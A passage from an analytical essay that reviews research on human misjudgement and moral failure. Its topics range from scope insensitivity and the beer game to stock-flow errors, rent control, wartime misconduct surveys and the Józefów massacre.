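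These people may have cared about the number of birds, but each saw only one figure, and hardly anyone knows whether 20,000 is a lot of birds. The questionnaires also described the deaths as less than 1% of the bird population in the two smaller cases and about 2% in the largest, so all three may have sounded tiny. The economist Richard Carson, defending the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, writes that researchers who used it blamed scope insensitivity on badly designed and run surveys. Boyle points out that shoppers can normally compare what is on offer, and cites a study in which people responded more to scale when the survey let them make comparisons too.

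That makes scope insensitivity mostly a judgement failure. People who care about birds can't easily judge how much concern a number deserves when they see it on its own. This matters little to someone with $25 to give away, but an official who never sees the alternatives might spend a whole budget saving 2,000 birds when the same money could have saved 200,000.

A related claim, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect, is that people give more to one person with a name and a face than to many anonymous people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph of a hungry little girl and read about her gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa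 gave $1.17.

Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. This seems to support cousin_it, who trusted instinct more than reflection.

However, the original effect may not be real. FORRT's database entry on the experiment, *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues, and records it as a failure. In the original, whether the victim was identifiable accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in donations. Maier and colleagues estimated that it accounted for none, with an upper margin of error of 0.3%. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that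 the effect also did not hold up in field experiments. If people don't favour the girl in the first place, there is no inconsistency for a lesson to remove, so the evidence that reflection makes people callous is also weak.

Compassion fade, in which concern shrinks as the number of victims grows, may also affect some people less than others. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found it in donations to environmental causes only among people who weren't environmentalists.

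### Distance

Milgram's participants obeyed less often when the learner sat in the same room. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested whether distance also makes killing easier, a question that armed drones have made more pressing. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their 2017 experiment, in which 317 students operated a fake machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs but harmed none. Each student received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine.

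Students who operated the machine by video link from another room killed more ladybugs than those who sat two feet away from it. Remote students who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was in the same building, so being out of the room seems to have mattered more than distance.

The effect on killing is uncertain, though. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), Katz, McManus and colleagues, including Rutchick, repeated the procedure and analysed 205 students. Those in another room killed 4.96 ladybugs on average beyond the required two, compared with 4.37 for those beside the machine. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Remote students did feel less bad about the task, scoring 5.06 for negative feelings on a nine-point scale,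 compared with 5.91 for the others.

Katz and colleagues found that the students who felt worst killed the fewest ladybugs, and suggest that distance leads people to kill more by dulling their feelings. But the students reported their feelings afterwards, and people who don't mind killing insects would both kill more and feel better about it. Only 4 of the 219 recruits dropped out when they learned what the task involved. The researchers had told them that such a machine could help to produce dye and extract DNA, and this respectable purpose may have done more than distance to make the killing acceptable.

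Distance can also affect whether people think they should help. *On having very long arms* (2016) found that people think someone has a stronger duty to help when the means of helping is near the victims, even if the helper is far away. For example, people might expect more of a pilot whose rescue drone is already near a flood than of one whose drone is hundreds of miles away. It is hard to see why the drone's distance should matter if both would arrive in time.

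The measured effects of distance are therefore in the direction the commenter expected, but they are small or uncertain. Ladybugs are also a poor substitute for people. The surveys about nuclear strikes, discussed later, are closer to the decisions that matter most.

### Ordering too much beer

The evidence is much stronger for complex systems. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the Beer Distribution Game to teach management students, and *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied how people play it. Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory manager. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing somebody a case costs $1 a week. The players try to keep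 the team's total costs as low as possible, but they aren't allowed to talk to one another.

Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a retailer wants to keep 12 cases in stock and every order arrives exactly three weeks later. From week 5 on, a careless retailer orders eight cases to replace the week's sales, plus however many it would take to bring the stock back up to 12. A careful retailer also counts the beer that is already on its way. At eight cases a week, the two previous orders should add up to 16, so the careful retailer's order is

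8 + (12 − stock) + (16 − cases on their way).

| Week | Careless: delivery | Careless: stock after sales | Careless: new order | Careful: delivery | Careful: stock after sales | Careful: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
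| 11 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

In week 5, eight cases leave the shop and only four arrive, so the stock falls to eight. The careless retailer orders four extra cases to fill the gap. These haven't come by week 6, so the retailer orders them again, along with four more, and in week 7 orders them a third time. All this beer then arrives, and by week 11 the shop has 32 cases in stock. The retailer orders nothing from week 10 to week 13, so nothing arrives from week 13 to week 16, and the shop runs out again.

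The careful retailer places one large order and then goes back to ordering eight a week. This is difficult in week 7, when the shelves are empty but the right decision is to order nothing extra. Sterman compares the careless rule to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry.

The careless retailer also causes trouble for the wholesaler, who sees orders rise from 4 to 20 and then fall to zero. A wholesaler who reacts in the same way will send the distributor orders that swing even more. And if the wholesaler runs out of stock, the retailer's deliveries take longer than three weeks, which gives the retailer another reason to panic.

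The players in the 11 games Sterman analysed were MIT students and business executives, and their teams' costs averaged $2,028. If every player had followed a simple rule that counted the beer they had ordered but not yet received, the team would have spent $204, using only information the players had. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Sterman left out other games because the players' records contained errors, but teams in those games tended to do slightly worse.

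To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule like the retailer's to each player's orders. On average, players gave the beer on its way only 34% of the weight they gave the beer in stock, and only 5 of the 44 gave it more than two-thirds. In a team called Grizzly, the factory manager ignored the beer on its way. The distributor's orders peaked at 20 cases a week, but the factory's peaked at 50. The factory later had 69 cases in stock and few buyers. In another team, Suds, the distributor's orders went up to 50, but the factory manager counted the beer on its way, and the factory's orders rose by slightly less than the distributor's.

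After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew demand rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. They blamed their losses on fickle customers, and some refused to believe the real figures. Hardly any suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. Many wanted better forecasts of demand, but these would not have helped players who kept reordering beer they had already ordered.

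This counts as a failure under any moral theory, because the players did badly by their own standard. It could reflect poor judgement or poor coordination. The players shared a goal and had no conflict of interest, but a player who expects the others to panic has a sensible reason to order extra. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how customer demand would vary. The swings persisted, so they can't be excused by ignorance of demand. In a 2014 experiment with Elena Katok and Sterman, they removed much of the uncertainty about what teammates would do. Orders became significantly steadier, but the swings didn't disappear. Poor judgement and poor coordination therefore both seem to contribute.

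### Confusing a stock with a flow

Players who ignore beer they have ordered but not yet received may be making a more basic error about stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up, such as the water in a bath, and flows add to it or drain it. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a department store each minute, and asked when the store contained the most people.

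The number inside keeps growing as long as more people enter than leave, even if arrivals are slowing down. Suppose a shop opens at 10 o'clock:

| Hour | Enter | Leave | Inside at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 11–12 | 80 | 30 | 90 |
| 12–1 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 1–2 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The shop is fullest at 1 o'clock, although arrivals were highest, and the crowd was growing fastest, in the hour before noon.

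Cronin and colleagues showed participants a graph of people entering and leaving a store. Nearly all could read off when the most people entered, but fewer than half worked out when the store was fullest. Many chose a time when arrivals were at their peak or exceeded departures by the most. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock (here, the number of people in the store) follows the same pattern as its flows. Many participants had substantial training in science or mathematics, so the arithmetic can't have been too hard for them. Participants still made these errors when the experiments used a table instead of a graph, or a more familiar story.

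The same mistake can affect people's views on public policy. A government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt, but voters who confuse the two may think the debt is falling. In another study, by Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, most of the MIT students believed that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could level off while emissions stayed well above the amount nature removes. Someone who believes this could sincerely want to stop global warming but still support a policy that can't do it.

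### A fishery with only one owner

Overfishing is the standard example of a coordination failure. Each boat gains from catching more fish, and everybody shares the loss when the fish run out. If that is the whole explanation, a single owner should manage a fishery well.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), the economist Erling Moxnes asked 83 people, mostly professionals from Norway's fisheries sector, to run a simulated fishery that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, so no competitor could take what they left in the sea. They still bought too many ships and ended up, on average, with about 60% more capacity than the best plan required.

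A small model shows how an owner could make this mistake. (It is much simpler than the simulation that Moxnes used.) Suppose the sea holds 1,000 tonnes of fish before fishing starts, and each boat catches 4% of the remaining fish every year. If there are S tonnes of fish, they grow by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000)

tonnes a year. Growth is fastest at 500 tonnes, because a small population has few parents and a large one runs short of food.

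| Boats | Catch in the first year | Fish left in the long run | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 8 | 320 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 64 tonnes |

With 60% more boats, the owner eventually catches 36% less fish. But the larger fleet looks like an excellent investment in the first-year figures, because most of the early catch comes from the stock that built up before anyone fished there. An owner who mistakes that stock for yearly growth will keep buying boats. By the time catches fall, the owner has spent the money and most of the fish are gone.

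Moxnes's experiment is valuable because it separates competition for fish from misjudgement of fish stocks, two causes of overfishing that usually occur together. Property rights or quotas can stop people from racing one another for fish, but they won't help if the people who set the quotas or own the rights misjudge how many fish the sea can replace. Inexperience is also a poor explanation for the participants' mistakes, since most of them worked in the fisheries sector, though few people in any job manage an untouched fishery from the beginning.

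### Running a simulated society

In *The Logic of Failure*, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes experiments in which he had people run simulated societies. In one, 12 people each took a turn as the all-powerful ruler of Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa. They tried to improve life there, and at first most of them succeeded. They brought in better medical care and more food, and the population grew, but in most cases it eventually outgrew the food supply and there was a famine.

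In another simulation, 48 people each served as mayor of an invented German town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years. The mayors who governed well made more decisions, asked why things happened, and tested their guesses before acting on them. The worse ones jumped between subjects or retreated to small problems they knew how to solve. Intelligence test scores didn't predict who would do well. These findings are correlations in small groups, and which strategies succeed in a simulation depends on its designer's beliefs about how societies work. But the early success and later collapse in Tanaland match what an owner would see in the overbuilt fishery.

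Dörner wondered whether good intentions combined with stupidity had done more harm than evil intentions combined with intelligence. We can't tell from the simulations, because every participant had good intentions, but they show that a benevolent ruler with unlimited power could cause a famine by accident. People who argue about whether a ruler's values are good enough leave out this possibility.

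### Beliefs about the economy

Voters have to judge a system much larger than Lohhausen without being shown its rules. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2022), Peter Andre, Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues asked about 6,500 American adults and 1,500 experts to predict how inflation and unemployment would respond to changes such as higher taxes or a jump in oil prices. They gave everyone the same background information.

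The two groups differed most strikingly over interest rates. Experts typically expected a higher rate to reduce inflation, which is why central banks raise rates when prices are climbing. The public on average expected it to increase inflation. Andre and colleagues found that members of the public often thought of businesses paying more for their loans and passing the cost on to customers. Experts were more likely to think of demand, since people who pay more to borrow have less to spend.

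The public's belief that higher interest rates cause inflation has some basis, because borrowing is a cost, but it overlooks a larger effect in the opposite direction. Someone who believes this could vote against a government because of the policy that was bringing prices under control. However, the experts also disagreed, sometimes even about whether a change would push inflation up or down, so their average answer is a better guide than any one expert's.

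In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2018), Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen offer an evolutionary explanation of such errors. They argue that our minds evolved for exchange in small groups, where it was important to spot cheats, share fairly and compete with rival groups, and that we apply the same instincts to modern economies. For instance, people may treat trade between two countries as a contest between rival groups and conclude that one country's gain must be the other's loss. This would be a clear case of distributional shift, because they would be relying confidently on instincts that evolved for different conditions.

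In one of the many replies published alongside the article, Ben Tappin, Robert Ross and Ryan McKay questioned whether ordinary people hold the beliefs in question. Boyer and Petersen had used hostility to immigration as an example, but Tappin and colleagues pointed to surveys in which opinions varied widely and many people thought immigrants were good for the economy. This variation means instinct can't be the whole explanation, and upbringing, politics and the news probably explain much of the rest. It doesn't refute the theory, since an idea can come easily to people without everybody accepting it. But the theory is harder to test if it fits both the people who hold a belief and the people who don't.

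### Rent control in San Francisco

Boyer and Petersen also list the belief that price controls have their intended effect. San Francisco provides an unusually good test. In 1994 its voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings, but only those built before 1980. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019), Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these buildings and their tenants with similar buildings and tenants where construction came just after the cut-off. A building's age was fixed long before the vote, so neither landlords nor tenants could choose whether the new rule covered them.

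The law did help the tenants it covered, who became about 20% less likely to move and more likely to stay in the city. But landlords responded by selling apartments to people who would live in them, or by redeveloping their buildings, which cut the rental housing in the affected buildings by 15%. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this raised rents across the city by about 5%. At that rate, a tenant the law doesn't protect would pay an extra $100 a month for an apartment that would otherwise cost $2,000.

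Whether the voters made a mistake depends on what they wanted. Tenants who voted to protect their own homes succeeded, and they may not have cared much about people who would move to the city later. That would be a matter of values or self-interest. Voters who hoped to make San Francisco affordable for everyone misjudged the consequences because they overlooked how landlords would respond. Diamond and colleagues suggest that a subsidy or tax credit could protect tenants from rising rents with less harm to the supply of housing. The choice between the two policies depends on facts about landlords that a well-meaning voter might not think to ask about.

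### What improves people's choices

Experience helps less than we might expect. Sterman argues that seeing bad results isn't enough when people misunderstand their cause, since a player who blames the customers will spend the next game trying to predict them. Being more consistent doesn't help much either. When Sterman replaced the players with rules that copied their habits without the random variation, costs fell by only about 5%. The best version of the rule would have cut them by 90%.

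When Croson and Donohue let players see how much beer everyone else had in stock, the swings became somewhat smaller, mainly because the players nearest the factory could better anticipate orders. But people still gave too little weight to the beer they had ordered but not yet received. A display of the total cases on order might work better, because players tend to forget that number.

The way a problem is presented can also affect people's judgement. In an experiment with 148 people, Helen Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) found that participants made fewer stock-and-flow errors when the presentation drew attention to the overall pattern instead of individual points. Similarly, surveys that let people compare several levels of a benefit make them more sensitive to numbers. But Boyle warns that such surveys may also lead people to exaggerate even more how much they would pay.

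Teaching the underlying principle looks more promising. Sterman reported in 2010 that students at MIT did better on the department-store problem after an introductory course on systems of this kind. It is much less certain that they would remember what they learned years later, while running a company or a ministry. Banks in the mortgage bubble (covered in a later section) employed many people with mathematical training.

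Simulations can also speed up feedback. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and players can learn the same afternoon that customers bought eight cases every week. San Francisco's voters waited 25 years for a careful estimate of their rent law's effects. By then, many of the people paying the higher rents were people who had been too young to vote on the law.

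## Evidence from war: surveys, archives and case studies

Soldiers are under pressure from authority, danger and their comrades' opinions all at once, and modern weapons let them kill from far away. Wars also leave records of choices that killed people, which no laboratory can produce. But nobody assigned these pressures at random, so most of the evidence has more than one possible explanation.

### American troops in Iraq

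In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV gave an anonymous survey to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. It was the first of these teams to ask about ethics as well as mental health. As Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture was acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. About 10% admitted that they had stolen from noncombatants, hit or kicked them, or damaged property unnecessarily.

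According to the Sun Journal, 62% of the soldiers and 66% of the marines said that their team had suffered a casualty or that they knew someone who had died or been badly hurt. The true rate of mistreatment may well be higher than the reported figure, because the survey relied on troops to admit to conduct that could end their careers.

Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said that troops who had such thoughts hadn't acted on them, and credited good leadership. One in ten troops admitted doing so, but she was partly right. Over half of the troops didn't endorse respect for civilians, yet most of them must have avoided mistreating anyone. Many therefore behaved better than their stated opinions, unlike Milgram's participants, who did something they believed was wrong.

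The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that soldiers were roughly twice as likely to mistreat civilians if they were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem. Nobody had established that mental health problems caused by war lead troops to hurt civilians, according to the Department of Defense's 2008 report to Congress, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*. The department thought it more likely that troops did things in combat and felt guilty or depressed about them later.

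*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence, from a survey of 421 soldiers in one brigade in Iraq. It scored each soldier's combat experience from 0 to 45. Each extra point multiplied the odds of mistreating civilians by about 1.07, after allowing for mental health, age, rank and other differences. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base scored 19.1 on average, compared with 8.2 for the rest. At that rate, the gap between the two groups would roughly double the odds.

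Soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating civilians, but this difference disappeared when Warner and colleagues adjusted for combat and the other factors. They conclude that intense combat is associated with misconduct and PTSD is not. The evidence for a link with combat is much stronger than the evidence against a link with PTSD. Only 28 soldiers admitted mistreating civilians, and 8 of them had PTSD. Twenty-eight cases are too few to separate nine possible influences reliably, so PTSD could still have a moderate effect.

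### An hour or so of ethics training

Warner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training could improve soldiers' behaviour. An American general in Iraq had ordered the training after a second survey, in 2007, found about as much misconduct as the first. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught those below them, until everyone in the division had taken part. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups who fought together watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed them with their own leader, who had a script of points to cover.

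Warner and colleagues compared a random sample of the brigade from before the training with another sample taken three to four months after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
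| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be chance, but the other changes in the table are too large for that. These are impressive results for about an hour of discussion, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the training caused them. Every soldier in the brigade received it, so we don't know how an untrained brigade would have changed over the same months.

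In particular, the war may have become less intense. By the second survey, the soldiers had been in Iraq about three times as long as at the first. Yet 51% said they had been attacked or ambushed during the deployment, compared with 50% the first time. If hardly anyone came under attack for the first time in the seven or so months between the surveys, those months were probably quieter. Violence was falling across much of Iraq at the time. Since combat was the best predictor of misconduct, less combat could explain part of the improvement.

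Warner and colleagues reply that behaviour normally gets worse during a deployment. Among all the soldiers in the 2007 survey, those who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on comparing different units at one time, and those units may have differed in other ways.

The training also told soldiers which answers their commanders wanted. Anonymity removes the fear of punishment, but not soldiers' wish to think well of themselves. This is a bigger problem for their answers about what they would do, where some of the largest gains were, than for their reports of what they had done. Warner and colleagues considered a randomised trial impossible in a war zone. But a commander who can't train everyone at once could draw lots to decide which companies go first, and compare them with the companies still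 waiting.

If the training did work, it was probably by making clear what soldiers' leaders expected and making it easier to report a friend, rather than by giving soldiers new values in 90 minutes. The Marine Corps increased its values training for recruits from 14 hours to 41.5. The Department of Defense told Congress about the extra hours but gave no evidence of their effect on behaviour.

### Fighter pilots and an old comrade's fame

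Soldiers also take risks that nobody has ordered them to take. In a Second World War dogfight, no superior could control whether a pilot pressed an attack or broke it off. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) uses this freedom to study status, with records of 5,081 German fighter pilots who together shot down nearly 55,000 Allied aircraft.

The German armed forces published a daily bulletin, which newspapers printed and radio stations broadcast. Of the about 18 million men who served, it praised fewer than 2,000 by name, and only 60 of those were fighter pilots. Ager and colleagues studied what happened to a pilot when the bulletin praised somebody who used to fly in his squadron.

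Pilots who had a former comrade praised in the bulletin at some point shot down an average of 0.7 aircraft in an ordinary month, and 2.7% of them left the records for good, mostly because they had died. In a month when such praise appeared, they shot down an average of 1.4, and 4.1% left the records.

Those figures don't prove that the praise was responsible. Pilots in the same squadron share weather, orders and enemies, so one pilot's success may come in a busy month for all of them. Ager and colleagues therefore studied only former comrades, who had since moved to different squadrons, and compared them with other pilots flying in the same month. After allowing for squadron, aircraft, skill and front, a former comrade's mention was still associated with 0.38 more victories and a 75% higher risk of leaving the records.

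As a further check, they found pilots who had scored about as well as the ones in the bulletin but hadn't been mentioned. If shared talent or training explained the results, these men's former comrades should also have improved, but they didn't. Former comrades of the mentioned pilots did. Walter Schuck, for example, had been shooting down about 10 aircraft a month. In June 1944 the bulletin praised Franz Doerr, with whom he had last flown 20 months earlier, and Schuck shot down 30 that month.

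The matching could exaggerate the difference in deaths, because a pilot praised in 1944 might have a match from 1942, when flying was far less dangerous. The comparison of pilots in the same month doesn't have this problem, and it also shows a rise in danger.

Good pilots and average ones paid very different prices. The figures here are changes relative to the comrades of the unmentioned pilots.

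| Pilots | Extra victories a month | Rise in risk of leaving the records |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20% | 1.01 | 82% (could be chance) |
| Other 80% | 0.23 | 164% |

An average pilot therefore ran more than two and a half times his usual risk for about one extra victory every four months. Ager and colleagues can't tell whether the air force gained overall, because they don't know what it cost to replace the pilots who died.

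They attribute the effect to personal rivalry. A former comrade's mention did little to change a pilot's chances of promotion, and there was no fixed number of mentions to compete for. Pilots also didn't respond when the bulletin praised a stranger from their home region, although the data on birthplaces cover fewer than 200 men. Pilots' own accounts fit this explanation. In his diary, the ace Heinz Knoke noted that several old comrades had died, and then wrote of his "keen disappointment" at missing the chance to score as they had. When Werner Mölders had to spend three days in Berlin, he agreed to go only if his rival Adolf Galland stayed on the ground for as long, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, consented.

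This is much better evidence about status than the examples in the LessWrong debate, because the theory's prediction could have failed. It also supports the commenter who counted military glory among the superstimuli. A few words in a bulletin changed how men behaved when their lives were at risk. The pilots were serving a genocidal government, so their extra effort did them no credit by common-sense morality.

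### Presidents who grew up in the South

A leader who cares too much about reputation risks other people's lives. In *Honor and War* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey looked for this by comparing the international disputes of American presidents who grew up in the South with those of other presidents. About a third of presidents grew up in the South, and according to a good deal of research, people there put unusual weight on answering insults and never looking weak.

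Under Southern presidents, disputes were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. Dafoe and Caughey illustrate the difference with John F. Kennedy, from Massachusetts, and Lyndon Johnson, from Texas. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that he would have looked like a coward if he had let the communists take South Vietnam.

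The comparison depends on about a dozen Southerners, so a few unusual presidencies could strongly affect it. Voters may also have preferred a Southerner when they wanted a president more willing to fight. Dafoe and Caughey looked for other features of Southern presidencies that could explain the pattern and found none that seemed to, but it is hard to rule out every alternative with so few presidents.

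The results also don't show that Southern presidents chose badly. If a president wins more disputes by refusing to back down, concern for reputation may serve the country well, at least in the disputes it wins. We can't tell from a count of victories whether it was right to fight. The study's main contribution is to suggest that the wish not to look weak, a motive from ordinary social life, can carry over to decisions about war.

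### Would citizens approve of a nuclear strike?

Citizens are further from the fighting than pilots or presidents, and face no danger when they give an opinion. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war, modelled on the situation in 1945, in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and the United States had invaded. Another 20,000 American soldiers would die in conquering Iran. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

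When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, about 56% of people preferred it to continuing the invasion. Sagan and Valentino told another group that it would kill 2 million, and about 48% still preferred it. Around 60% said they would approve if the president used it. The second version had 100 Iranian civilians die for each American soldier saved, compared with 5 in the first, yet support was only about 8 percentage points lower. Similarly, shoppers offered much the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. In both studies, the size of the number had little effect because each person saw only one.

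But scope insensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because even the smaller strike deliberately kills 100,000 civilians. Support was higher, at about 67%, when conventional bombs would kill the same number. So people had some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, but most of them set aside the rule against killing civilians when American lives were at stake. That looks more like a failure of values than of judgement, at least by the standard of common-sense morality. A consequentialist might defend the smaller strike if ending the war would prevent even more civilian deaths, but nothing in the scenario suggested that it would.

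Later studies found more resistance. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the question about conventional bombing, with variations that brought in law and ethics. They found that most Americans believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Carpenter and Montgomery think a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found that people were less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading vivid details of their effects.

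Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked similar questions in Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found that many people there, like many Americans, were willing to support nuclear strikes that offered a military advantage.

None of these percentages is a reliable measure of how many people support killing civilians. Someone may sincerely hold the rule against it and still not think of that rule while reading about dead American soldiers. A public debate before a real attack might remind people of the rule, although a government at war would have strong reasons to talk about the soldiers instead. Answering a survey also requires no sacrifice and kills nobody, so the answers can't show what respondents would do with a gun.

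### The massacre at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, about 500 German policemen from Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived in the Polish village of Józefów. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg, too old for the army. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had to round up the village's 1,800 Jews. They were to send the men of working age to a camp and shoot the women, children and old people. Trapp then offered to let any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task step out.

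About a dozen did. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements the policemen gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. By his estimate, between 10% and 20% of the men in the firing squads avoided shooting or asked to stop. Some hid or dawdled, and others told their sergeants that they couldn't go on. At least 80% kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people. Over the next 16 months or so, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

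Fear of punishment doesn't explain why the men took part. When the first man stepped out, Trapp protected him from an angry captain. The night before, Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann had refused to take part in shooting women and children, and received another duty. Browning adds that in decades of trials, no defendant had documented a case of anyone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

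Browning gives most weight to the men's relationships with each other. The shooting would go ahead whatever any one man did, so refusing meant leaving it to his comrades. It also meant looking weak in front of men he would live with for months in a hostile country. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to do it, not that it was wrong, because calling it wrong would have insulted everybody who stayed. The men also had only moments to decide. Browning discusses Milgram's experiments, but conformity seems to explain more than obedience does, because the major in command at Józefów wept and offered the men a way out.

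Distance made later killings easier for the policemen. At Józefów, each policeman walked into the woods beside the person he was about to shoot. Many were sick or badly shaken, and drank heavily that night. Afterwards, the battalion's main job was to force people onto trains, and auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting. The policemen found these operations far less upsetting, although even more people were killed in them.

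Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and came to a very different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argues that most Germans had absorbed an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews long before the war, and that few men stepped out because most of them thought the killing was right. He cites cruelty that nobody had ordered, photographs that policemen took as souvenirs, and an officer who brought his new wife to watch a round-up. Officers later had little trouble finding volunteers to hunt down Jews in hiding.

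Goldhagen's account implies a failure of values. On his account, the men wanted to kill Jews and would have wanted to in private as well, so their actions were aligned with their own values, which were monstrous by the standard of common-sense morality. Browning's account implies that pressure was decisive, and that many of the killers would have behaved differently in a different group, or if they could have refused without their comrades knowing. They would still be guilty, because a man who shoots a child to avoid looking weak cares far too little about the child. Browning's account therefore also includes a failure of values, but one that might never have appeared if the man had stayed in Hamburg.

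The evidence can't settle the matter completely, because the policemen had strong reasons to lie. German law treated killing from racial hatred more severely than killing under orders, so they would have talked about pressure and kept quiet about hatred. Goldhagen therefore rejected most of what they said in their own defence. Browning objected that this method almost guarantees Goldhagen's conclusion, since it excludes any sign of reluctance.

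Browning also pointed out that the battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg, who hadn't grown up in Germany. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they behaved differently from the others. The policemen also shot Polish civilians, and the auxiliaries who did much of the later killing were mostly not German. German antisemitism can't have been necessary for any of this, though years of propaganda must have made it easier to see the victims as people who didn't matter.

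Browning's explanation fits the first day better. Men who had wanted to kill Jews for years would hardly have been so distressed by their first opportunity. Goldhagen's account fits the later volunteers more easily, but repeated killing could also have changed them, as Browning believed. The same men went from vomiting in the woods at Józefów to joking about the killings over meals. In the experiments on markets and laboratory mice, repetition also wore down people's resistance over a few rounds of trading.

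### Restraint

French and Jack observe in *Dehumanizing the Enemy* that the great majority of modern professional combat troops never commit atrocities, and that for each infamous massacre there are thousands of engagements in which troops obey the laws of war. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, about 93% of soldiers reported no mistreatment of civilians in the previous three months, although 87% had experienced some kind of combat. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and advancing American soldiers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers.

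Restraint depends heavily on the people directly in charge. Hamm's *Taming America's Warriors* traces American war crimes since the First World War partly to poor supervision and training. In 2020, an official Australian inquiry reported credible evidence that the country's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. In some cases, patrol commanders had told new soldiers to shoot a prisoner so that they could make their first kill. These soldiers were taught to murder by their immediate superiors, the same people that ethics training in Iraq relied on to teach junior soldiers.

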